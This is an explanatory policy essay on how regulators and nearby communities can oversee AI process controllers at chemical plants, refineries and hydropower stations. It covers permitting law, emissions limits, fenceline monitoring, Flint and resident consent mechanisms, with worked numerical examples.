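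That regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The European Commission then has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards through a delegated act, detailed legislation it adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls this a two-year limbo. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and leaves no record explaining why.

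The concern is fair, but the gap is smaller than the article suggests. Under the postponed timetable, the AI Act's duties for such products would not have applied before August 2028 either, and the Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. However, the Regulation lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on training data and quality management, so a weak or late delegated act would leave workers with less protection. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

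European law sorts AI mainly by the product or sector it belongs to, and the categories happen not to include a chemical reactor's controller. At the solvent plant, the blower in the new gas line counts as a machine. If its supplier added a trained model that stopped it when someone came too close, that model would need an outside assessment and, later, would have to meet AI-specific rules. Neither requirement would apply to the AI controller on the reactor, although an error there could kill far more people.

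### OSHA, the EPA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Two agencies regulate American chemical plants, and their rules cover AI only through general wording. OSHA's change rule treats a new AI controller like any other change to process technology, and the employer authorises it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the danger to people outside the plant through its Risk Management Program. For the more hazardous processes, the program's change procedure closely follows OSHA's.

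Companies send the EPA a risk management plan, which they must update at least every five years and within six months of a change that requires a revised hazard analysis. The EPA might therefore not learn about the solvent plant's gas-return line until six months after the line started up. Neither programme requires an agency to approve an AI controller before a company connects it.

Changes that fail the screening criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 need advance approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and an AI controller on a reactor would go through the same screening. In September 2024 the NRC published joint principles on AI with ONR and the Canadian regulator. They cover existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life, and the documented case for its safety. The regulators also sort AI uses by how autonomous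 the system is and how serious its failure would be. These principles are advice and don't replace the licence conditions.

So the same AI-proposed change would be handled differently at three kinds of American site. A reactor operator might have to wait for a licence amendment. A chemical company holding enough dangerous material would follow its own procedure and tell the EPA later. A chemical company below the thresholds of both programmes would have only general duties.

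### Norway and China

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, asked the assurance company DNV to review the risks of AI in the petroleum industry. In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) expect companies to use AI first for documents, code and advice, and later for control functions such as lifting, drilling and well control. They don't expect companies to use it in safety functions soon, because the standards for those functions require so much proof.

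Havtil's rules rely on independent barriers, so they are not particularly strict about ordinary control software. Markussen and colleagues conclude that companies may find it easier to introduce AI in control functions than in safety functions. They also note that a barrier works only if something independent of the AI can detect that the process has become unsafe. A pressure trip can do this, but many complex operations have no equivalent. Operators are not a full substitute, because the software may not raise an alarm in an unfamiliar situation. The DNV team thinks understanding the process will usually help an operator more than understanding how the AI works.

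DNV also points out that the petroleum industry had no standards or guidelines specific to the safe use of AI. Havtil's rules mostly describe results rather than solutions, and companies usually meet them by following recognised standards. Without such a standard, each company has to show for itself that its use of AI meets the rules. DNV recommends joint industry guidelines, which is sound advice even though DNV sells related services. It reviewed literature and practice and did not test AI on an installation.

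China's best-known binding rules on AI apply to services for the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a language model that drafts proposals inside a refinery. General safety law still applies, including the Work Safety Law, which requires companies that adopt new technology to understand its safety characteristics, protect against its dangers and train their workers. Chinese organisations are also working on technical tests for industrial AI. CGTN's *As AI makes decisions for factories, who keeps it in check?* (2026) reports on a Beijing conference in December that included a forum on the reliability of industrial AI agents. Such forums can lead to standards but impose no duties on plants.

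### Whether regulators can check what they are told

All of these methods fail if the regulator cannot tell a good safety argument from a bad one. ONR emphasises that both regulators and companies need people who combine knowledge of AI with a deep understanding of the application. An inspector who lacks either may overlook something important, such as a relief valve or the contents of the training data. ONR is investing in further training for its inspectors, and HSE is building its own expertise. In their accounts of this work, neither regulator says how many inspectors could assess an AI controller today.

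A rule that required approval for every AI update would produce either a long queue or approvals without scrutiny. Suppose a national regulator has ten suitable inspectors, each with 200 days a year for reviews, for a total of 2,000 inspector-days. If 400 plants each retrain a controller twice a year and every review takes five days, the reviews would require 4,000 inspector-days. Reviewing only 50 major modifications a year, at 20 days each, would require 1,000.

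Funding is another constraint. Government departments paid for both British sandboxes through competitive grants, and ONR acknowledges that this makes it hard to help companies when they need it. It is considering industry funding, among other options. This could work for a shared programme, but companies should not be able to choose which of their own systems the regulator studies closely.

Inspectors also see mostly what the company gives them. The AI Act will entitle authorities to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and in some circumstances to the source code, but the solvent plant's controller probably isn't high-risk. Safety inspectors have general powers to demand documents from the plant, but these are less useful when the logs are on a vendor's computers abroad, or when the plant never kept the version of the controller that was running. A regulator could rely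 less on company evidence by keeping its own set of simulated upsets, which the developer has not seen, and asking the company to run the frozen controller through them while an inspector watches. The inspector should first check the company's simulator against plant records.

Chambers and colleagues describe a searchable database that grew out of HSE's survey of AI uses. Inspectors can use it to check whether anyone has reported a similar application before, and HSE staff continue to add examples.

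Several authorities may be involved in reviewing one proposal. At the solvent plant, these could include the Seveso authority, the environmental regulator, the labour inspectorate and the authorities that supervise machinery and AI products. Each might assume that another had checked the controller. Britain's nuclear sandbox put four regulators in the same discussions partly to avoid such fragmentation. In the EU, Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* describes delays in naming the national authorities for the AI Act, so some companies could not have known which authority to ask. A sensible arrangement would make the major-accident authority responsible for the whole proposal and let it call in the others.

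### AI-specific approval or existing safety law

People who think existing law is enough can reasonably argue that an overheated reactor is just as dangerous whether a person or an AI system raised its temperature, and that the law already requires the company to prevent an explosion. General duties also adapt quickly, while ONR argues that rules-based regimes have to wait for legislation and standards to mature. The AI Act's postponement supports ONR's argument. Extra approvals could reduce safety if they delayed a controller that kept the process steadier than a tired crew would.

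The case for AI-specific rules is stronger when it comes to evidence. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable does little to help an engineer decide how many simulated upsets a controller should pass. Work by Chambers and DNV suggests that familiar methods can miss AI failures and that recognised standards are lacking, whereas ordinary pressure vessels have methods and standards developed over decades. Social Europe adds that workers need to be able to trace and investigate a failure, which general law does not always guarantee.

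Formal approval of the AI itself would not solve these problems for long, because both the model and the plant change. It also would not address the main danger in the solvent proposal, which comes from the temperature and the pipework and would be the same if an engineer had suggested the change.

Basing approval on consequences would make more sense. Any proposal that could create a new type of major accident, or make a known one much more likely, would need the regulator's consent, whether a person or an AI proposed it. AI controllers would also have to meet rules on evidence, such as having a frozen and identifiable version, complete logs, and results from tests that the vendor had not seen in advance. A predetermined plan could cover routine retraining. For the chemical industry, this would extend the law in places where companies now approve their own major changes, and it would require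 more inspectors.

Companies could also notify the regulator of each AI controller that can change a running process, naming the vendor, the version and the variables it controls. A notice takes perhaps an hour to write and does not delay the work. If a controller failed dangerously at one plant, the regulator could warn every other site with that product the same day. HSE can't do this for most of the entries in its database, because they came from an anonymous survey.

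## Effects on nearby communities and ecosystems

An AI controller can stay within every limit in its approval and still increase noise, odour or pollution beyond the site. Neighbours did not choose its objective, usually can't see its logs, and receive little of the money it saves. They have a legal say mainly when a company builds something, but a controller can change a plant's effects on its surroundings without construction.

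### Costs that the objective leaves out

An AI controller's objective usually covers things the plant already meters and pays for, such as yield, steam and electricity. The controller is not designed to avoid harms to other people, which economists call external costs, unless engineers add those costs to the objective or set limits that forbid the harms.

| What neighbours notice | How a controller could cause it while improving its score |
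|---|---|
| Odour | It vents a tank more often to keep the pressure steady |
| Noise | It runs the blowers hardest at night, when electricity is cheap |
| Flaring | It keeps the reactor at full output and burns the surplus gas |
| Warmer river water | It slows the cooling-tower fans to save power |
| Accident risk | It holds the process closer to a limit, where the yield is better |

Engineers can subtract these harms from the score:

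score = value of product − cost of energy − w₁ · noise − w₂ · flaring − …

Each weight w is a judgement about how much a harm matters. Setting w₁, for example, means deciding how much a neighbour's sleep matters. The board and the regulator should make that decision after hearing from residents, rather than leaving it to a control engineer alone. Hard limits are usually better than weights for harms that are difficult to measure, such as odour and accident risk. Few plants have an instrument that registers odour as people experience it, and a higher accident risk may not change any reading until the accident happens.

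### A daily limit that permits large peaks

Suppose a permit limits a plant to 100 units of emissions an hour, averaged over a day. The plant can emit at most 160 units an hour. During nine hours at night, when electricity is cheap, production earns €10 for every unit emitted, compared with €6 during the other 15 hours. An optimiser will run the plant as hard as possible at night and slow it down by day:

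(160 × 9 + 64 × 15) / 24 = 100

The plant meets its daily limit exactly, but its emissions are 60% above that figure for nine hours. It earns €20,160 a day, compared with €18,000 at a steady 100 units.

One remedy is an hourly limit of 120 units. Another is to add a charge to the controller's objective, equal to €0.1 times the square of any hourly excess over 100 units. Moving one unit from day to night earns an extra €4, and the charge on the next unit reaches €4 when the excess is 20, so the controller stops at 120 units.

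| Rule | Nine night hours | Other 15 hours | Peak above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily average only | 160 | 64 | 60% |
| Hourly limit of 120 added | 120 | 88 | 20% |
| Charge on the excess instead | 120 | 88 | 20% |
| Same charge, night advantage doubled to €8 | 140 | 76 | 40% |

The hourly limit costs the company €1,440 a day, about 7% of its earnings. The charge gives the same result only while prices don't change, so a limit is the safer choice where short peaks can make people ill.

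A plant's average emissions can also understate residents' exposure, because night air is often calm and disperses pollution poorly. If each unit emitted at night produces twice the concentration in the neighbourhood as one emitted by day, the night-time schedule raises residents' average exposure by 16% compared with steady running, although the plant emits the same total.

### Hydropower and stranded fish

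Ecosystems can be sensitive to the speed of a change as well as its size. A hydropower optimiser controls when a plant releases water through its turbines, and electricity prices make sudden starts and stops profitable. When the flow drops quickly, young fish can become stranded on gravel banks or in pools that dry out. In artificial-stream experiments published in 2003, Jo Halvard Halleraker and colleagues found that far fewer young trout were stranded when the water level fell by less than 10 cm an hour than when it fell by more than 60 cm an hour.

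A ramping limit builds this result into the optimisation:

maximise Σ pₜ · Eₜ subject to hₜ₋₁ − hₜ ≤ 10 cm

Suppose an AI system running a hydropower plant would otherwise cut the flow from 100 to 20 m³ a second as soon as the evening peak ends, lowering the river by 60 cm. If the river level may fall by no more than 10 cm an hour, the cut takes six hours instead of a few minutes. During that time, about 864,000 m³ of extra water passes through the turbines and, with a 50 m drop, generates roughly 106 MWh. If that electricity sells for €40 per MWh, but the water could have been saved for the next peak, when the price is €100, the limit costs about €6,400 each time.

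A fine can fail where a limit works, because an optimiser that gains €6,400 from each rapid drop would accept a €5,000 penalty and keep the remaining €1,400. A limit on speed is not enough by itself, because the optimiser could still raise and lower the river slowly several times a day. The rules for Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River therefore let operators reduce the release by at most 2,500 cubic feet a second (71 m³) each hour and vary it by no more than 8,000 cubic feet a second within a day.

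### When savings per tonne survive higher output

AI controllers can also benefit the environment. A steadier process wastes less steam and sends less gas to the flare. But companies tend to report savings for each tonne of product or for one piece of equipment, whereas the air and the river receive the total:

total emissions = output × emissions per tonne

If the controller cuts energy use per tonne by a fraction s, output growth of s / (1 − s) cancels the saving. A 10% saving disappears when output rises by 11%, and a 40% saving when it rises by 67%. At the solvent plant, a 5% energy saving per tonne would not offset the promised 6% growth in output, and total energy use would rise by about 0.7% (1.06 × 0.95 ≈ 1.007). Yokogawa published no output figures with its 40% steam saving at Yokkaichi, so outsiders can't calculate whether the column's total steam use fell.

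Extra output from a cleaner plant may reduce emissions worldwide if it replaces output from a dirtier one, but that doesn't help the people who live beside the cleaner plant. A permit can protect them by limiting the plant's total annual emissions as well as its emissions per tonne of product.

### Flint's change of water source

People can also harm a community by changing its infrastructure without any AI. In April 2014 a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint, Michigan, from water bought from Detroit to water from the Flint River. City officials expected to save about $5 million. The river water was more corrosive, and the city did not add the corrosion inhibitor that Detroit used, so lead from old pipes entered the drinking water.

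Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell, and about rashes. General Motors stopped using it at its engine plant that October because it corroded parts. In March 2015 the city council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water, but the emergency manager refused. In July a spokesman for the state's environment department said that anyone worried about lead could relax.

Outside experts then confirmed residents' suspicions. Residents collected water samples from more than 250 homes for researchers at Virginia Tech, who found high lead levels. The paediatrician Mona Hanna-Attisha and her colleagues found that the share of young children with raised blood lead had grown from 2.4% to 4.9% since the switch. The city returned to Detroit's water in October 2015, about 18 months after the switch.

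The officials had a cost target and treated the complaints as a public-relations problem. An operating company could make the same mistake with an AI controller that is meeting its yield and energy targets. The company would do better to treat complaints as measurements, logging the time and wind direction for each one and comparing it with what the controller was doing then.

Suppose the company switches the controller on in six randomly chosen weeks and off in six others, and receives 12 odour complaints while it is on and four while it is off. If the controller made no difference and the complaints were independent, the chance of at least 12 of the 16 falling in the weeks it was on would be about 4%. This is good reason to investigate, and the test doesn't require examining the model. Several people may complain about the same event, though, so the company should count separate episodes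 rather than complaints.

### Permits, impact assessments and consultation

European and American environmental law mostly responds to physical changes and higher emissions. The table shows how it would probably treat three changes at a large chemical plant.

| Change | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the controller within its old limits | No new permit | No new permit |
| Raise output within the existing permit | Notice to the authority if the environment may be affected | Usually no new air permit |
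| Run the solvent reactor at 158 °C and return off-gas | Revised permit if the change is substantial, and a decision on whether it needs an impact assessment | Air permit if emissions rise enough, and a federal impact review only if a federal agency has a decision to make |

Under the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive, a company must tell the authority about any planned change that may affect the environment. It needs a permit before making a "substantial" change, one that may significantly harm health or the environment, and the public can comment on that permit. For most alterations to existing chemical plants, the authority decides case by case whether an environmental impact assessment is needed. The EU directive on these assessments covers construction and other physical interventions, so new software alone would rarely require one.

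The Seveso III Directive adds consultation about accident risk. Its *Article 15 Public consultation and participation in decision-making* gives the public concerned an early opportunity to comment on a significant modification that is subject to the directive's land-use planning rules. The authority must publish the subject of the project, the possible decisions or a draft decision, and where people can obtain information and send comments. Afterwards it must publish its decision, its reasons, and how it took the comments into account. The solvent-plant proposal would probably qualify because it makes a serious accident much more likely. The authority would then have to respond to residents' comments, but residents could not veto the proposal.

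*Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the Seveso law, also requires that information about a site be permanently available to the public and updated where necessary after such modifications. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, cautions that providing information does not guarantee effective communication. A summary for the solvent plant's neighbours should therefore list the chemicals and also explain what they might smell or hear and what to do in an accident. *Seveso III* (Swords, 2015), a paper for process engineers, links consultation to a United Nations convention on environmental information, participation and access to justice, and to four other EU directives.

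In the United States, a large source of air pollution generally needs a new permit for a physical or operational change that significantly increases its emissions. For the organic vapours that help form smog, an increase of 40 tons a year can be significant. Federal rules do not count a higher production rate or longer operating hours as such a change unless an existing permit condition forbids them. An AI controller that runs a plant closer to its permitted capacity can therefore raise actual emissions without a new permit or a public comment period.

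Smaller pollution sources need state permits, and the public may soon have less say in whether they are granted. Marketplace's *Proposed EPA rollbacks could nix public comment requirements for data centers* (2026) reports that the EPA proposed letting states decide whether to take public comments on permits for "minor" sources. Amanda Garcia of the Southern Environmental Law Center said the category includes some large industrial sites and power plants that have accepted emission caps to qualify. The EPA replied that the proposal doesn't change emission standards and that states could keep their present procedures. Even so, in a state that dropped comments, neighbours might not learn of a new source until it started up.

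The National Environmental Policy Act requires impact assessments for major federal actions, such as licensing a hydropower dam, but rarely for a private chemical plant with a state air permit. AP's *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews* (2025) cites a study in which these reviews often ran to nearly 600 pages and took almost five years.

The Senate voted 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026 to pass a bill that would shorten the permitting process, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) reports that the bill would set a 150-day deadline for certain lawsuits and generally limit them to people who had raised the issue in sufficiently detailed comments. The comment requirement would suit objections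 to a dam's location better than objections to its AI optimiser, because nobody can comment in advance on behaviour that appears a year after approval.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system might affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. However, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* shows that the requirement exempts systems in point 2 of Annex III, which the law firm Freshfields identifies as the entry on critical infrastructure. A city that used AI as a safety component in its water supply would not have to make this assessment. Neither would the solvent plant, whose controller probably isn't high-risk.

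### Measuring benzene at the refinery fence

Regulators can protect neighbours without understanding the AI system if they measure what crosses the fence. American oil refineries have had to do this since 2018 for benzene, which causes cancer. EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Sampling tubes along the boundary collect benzene for two weeks at a time. The refinery subtracts the lowest reading from the highest, which removes most of the background pollution.
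2. It averages the latest 26 differences, about a year's worth. If the average exceeds 9 micrograms per cubic metre after rounding, the refinery must act.
3. It must start looking for the root cause within five days of finding the exceedance, and finish both the analysis and its first corrections within 45 days.
4. If the next sample is still above 9, or the corrections need more time, it must send the EPA and the state a plan within 60 days.

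Exceeding the action level is not itself a violation, as EPA's *Fenceline Monitoring Data Collection and Reporting* explains, but failing to respond is. In spring 2025, EPA concluded its first case to resolve violations of this rule. A refinery had identified a leaking tank and taken it out of service, and the benzene level began to fall, but the company then put the tank back into use. The annual average had reached 290 micrograms, more than 30 times the action level. The company agreed to deal with the sources and install real-time monitors.

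The yearly average has the same weakness as the daily limit in the emissions example. If 25 periods average 5 micrograms and one averages 100, the yearly average is 8.7, which rounds to 9 and triggers no action. AFPM's *Fenceline Monitoring for Benzene*, from the refiners' trade association, notes that the average can also stay above the limit for as many as 25 periods, or nearly a year, after a repair. Real-time monitors would help with both problems and let investigators compare a peak with an AI controller's log.

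Benzene levels have fallen considerably under the rule. The Environmental Integrity Project (2020), an advocacy group, found 10 refineries above the action level in the third quarter of 2019. The Daily Climate's *Cancer-causing benzene levels were cut in half at US refineries in 2023* reports six in the 2023 data.

The Environmental Defense Fund's *Benzene Pollution from Oil Refineries Decreased Nationally in Recent Years* draws on the group's peer-reviewed analysis of 119 refineries and reports that average benzene levels have dropped by 50% since monitoring began. Between 2018 and 2023, levels in Texas and Louisiana were more than five times those in California and Washington, and refinery size did not explain the gap well. At the worst sites, high readings recurred in the same places.

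Some of the improvement may have other causes. The EPA strengthened several emission controls in the same 2015 rule, and one of the ten worst refineries, in Philadelphia, shut down after an explosion in 2019. There was also no comparison group of refineries without monitors. Still, publishing the readings and requiring companies to find the source probably helped, because companies can't repair leaks they haven't noticed. The recurring high readings show that monitoring is much less effective when nobody enforces the response.

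TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, where Honeywell's AI predicts drops in steam pressure, is also among the ten worst. The ranking covers years before the pilot's results were published, so it can't be used to judge the AI's effect. A benzene monitor would also miss much of that effect, because the pilot aims to prevent flaring, which neighbours would mostly notice as light, noise and pollutants other than benzene.

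### The legal status of fenceline monitoring

The refinery rule is still in force. The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule's 2024 amendments, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Petroleum Refinery Sector Rule (NESHAPs / NSPS)*, but the monitoring requirement dates from 2015. The agency's September 2025 alert was its first under the second Trump administration. Beveridge & Diamond's *It’s Déjà Vu All Over Again* notes that the EPA did not claim widespread noncompliance in the alert.

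Similar protection for people near chemical plants has largely stalled. A 2024 rule required about 218 plants to monitor up to six pollutants, according to the Environmental Integrity Project. Mother Jones' *Trump is unraveling a hard-won rule to reduce toxic pollution* (2026) reports that the president gave more than 50 plants two-year exemptions in 2025 and issued 20 more in July 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026) reports that the July exemptions came two days before monitoring was due to start. eCFR's *Fenceline monitoring provisions* shows that the provisions were still in the federal code on 17 August 2026, but the EPA planned to propose a rewrite in the autumn.

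Outsiders may also lose an official role in detecting methane leaks. Under the Super Emitter Program, certified third parties could find large leaks by remote sensing and notify the companies. The EPA proposed ending the program in October 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions To Oil And Natural Gas Methane Standards* (2026). National Law Review's *EPA’s Second OOOOb/c Proposal* reports that the agency considers the program nearly redundant because of other monitoring rules and believes parts of it lack a legal basis. But the same proposal may also change some of those rules. Independent measurements are more valuable when a plant uses an AI optimiser, because the optimiser may have acted on wrong readings from the company's own instruments.

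### How residents can take part

Monitoring detects harm after it has begun. Residents can influence a change earlier through an advisory panel, a seat on the review panel, a negotiated agreement or the power to halt it. The evidence on these arrangements consists mostly of individual cases, none involving AI controllers.

Advisory panels are the easiest form of oversight to set up and to ignore, but they are harder to ignore when they have their own funding. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Alaskan communities formed a citizens' council for Prince William Sound. The company that runs the Valdez oil terminal funds it under a long-term contract, while towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native organisations choose its members. The council can only advise, but it commissioned its own research on benzene from tanker loading. The terminal later installed vapour controls at two berths,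 though federal rules also required them, so the change can't be credited to the council alone.

A seat on the solvent plant's review panel would let a resident question a proposal before the company has committed money to it. There is no good evidence on such seats. In France, residents sit on official commissions that monitor the most hazardous industrial sites, but the commissions discuss and advise and do not approve technical changes. One resident among eight specialists could easily become a token member. Two residents with their own engineer and the right to send a written objection to the board would have more influence.

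Communities can negotiate agreements that require more of a company than the law does. In 2000 the Stillwater Mining Company in Montana signed a binding "good neighbor agreement" with three local groups. The agreement set stricter water-quality triggers than the state did, and the company pays for technical experts who advise the groups. It stayed in force after the company changed owners. A similar contract could require the solvent plant to publish hourly emissions and notify residents before widening the AI controller's limits. But the Montana groups had leverage because they were challenging the mine's permits, which many communities can't afford to do.

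In Flint, the elected council had no power to halt the city's switch to a new water source, which lasted seven months after the council voted to end it. A power to halt changes could let residents trigger a return to a plant's previous approved settings without closing the plant, which avoids most of the danger of an emergency shutdown.

### Trade secrets, security and technical help

Companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold information, since a competitor could learn from a controller's reward function and an attacker could use a list of vessels and safety systems. Neighbours seldom need these details, but they do need the limits on emissions, the accident scenarios that could reach them, a plain description of what the controller optimises, and the measured results. An independent engineer can examine the withheld information under a confidentiality agreement and report whether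 the public description is accurate.

Secrecy can conceal important differences between plants. *Regional inequalities in benzene exposures across the European petrochemical industry* examined 156 facilities and attributed about a third of benzene emissions to site-specific practices, including pollution controls and diligence, that are confidential or may be impossible to quantify. An AI controller's settings would be another hidden source of differences between plants.

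In February 2026 the EPA proposed ending a requirement that companies give chemical hazard information to members of the public who ask for it, citing security as a reason. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that people would instead use an online tool with limited search functions. The requirement would otherwise take effect in May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. Since 2000, Americans have been able to read the most sensitive material, companies' worst-case accident scenarios, in federal reading rooms, where they can take notes but not copies. This compromise makes it harder to collect data on hundreds of targets but still lets neighbours learn about a nearby plant.

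Documents are of little use to people who can't interpret them. *THRIVEair* describes a community-based network that grew out of organising by the residents' group Philly Thrive and measured benzene in the neighbourhood near the closed Philadelphia refinery from June 2023 to June 2024. Such a network provides data that fenceline monitors do not, since the EPA, as quoted by AFPM, says those monitors are not intended to measure benzene levels in the community. The operating company should pay for this kind of help, but residents should choose the experts, preferably through a fund that the company can't cut after an unwelcome result.

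### Compensation without a lawsuit

Civil liability helps people who can prove an injury, but it is slow and poorly suited to months of noise or odour. Flint residents waited until November 2021, more than seven years after the city switched its water source, for a judge to approve a settlement of about $626 million. Official penalties don't compensate neighbours. For England, *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences* lists the standard responses to a breach of the major-accident regulations as a warning, a formal caution or prosecution.

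An operating company could agree to pay nearby households automatically whenever a public monitor's reading exceeds a limit. In the emissions example, the company earns €2,160 a day more from nightly peaks than from steady running. If 2,000 households live nearby, paying each one €0.12 for each of the nine hours would cancel that gain. Engineers would have to include the payment in the controller's objective; otherwise the controller would keep producing peaks and the company would keep paying. Payments shouldn't replace limits, because a poor household may accept money for a risk that a richer one would refuse.

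### When a local veto blocks a safer plant

The main objection to a local veto is that residents may reject a change that would protect them. A new furnace may look threatening even if it replaces a more dangerous one, and a town that refuses a waste plant may leave the waste in leaking drums somewhere else. Residents may also bear most of the disturbance while people elsewhere get most of the benefit.

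Two attempts to find sites for hazardous-waste plants suggest that denying towns a veto doesn't make the plants easier to site. A 1980 Massachusetts law required developers to negotiate compensation with host towns but gave the towns no simple right to refuse. Local opposition defeated the proposals anyway, and no new plant opened under the law. Alberta instead asked towns to volunteer and let them withdraw. Swan Hills voted 79% in favour, and its plant opened in 1987. The two cases also differ in geography and politics, but people may negotiate more readily when they know they can refuse.

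Swan Hills also shows that the voters may not be the people most affected. In 1996 an accident at the plant released toxic chlorinated compounds, and officials advised people to limit how much local game and fish they ate. This advice mattered most to Indigenous communities who hunted in the area but had not been able to vote in the town. A consent process should therefore include everyone in the area an accident or discharge could reach.

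A temporary halt does much less harm than a permanent veto. The solvent plant's larger relief valve would prevent an average of €45,000 of harm a year, so delaying it by one month would allow about €3,750 of expected harm, while refusing it would allow €45,000 every year. Residents could have the power to impose a 30-day pause, which the regulator could extend, on any change that increases emissions or accident risk outside the fence. Changes that reduce both could go ahead once an engineer whom the residents trust has confirmed that they do. If an AI system proposed the larger valve together with a higher reactor temperature, the company could install the valve at once and leave the temperature at 150 °C until the pause ended.
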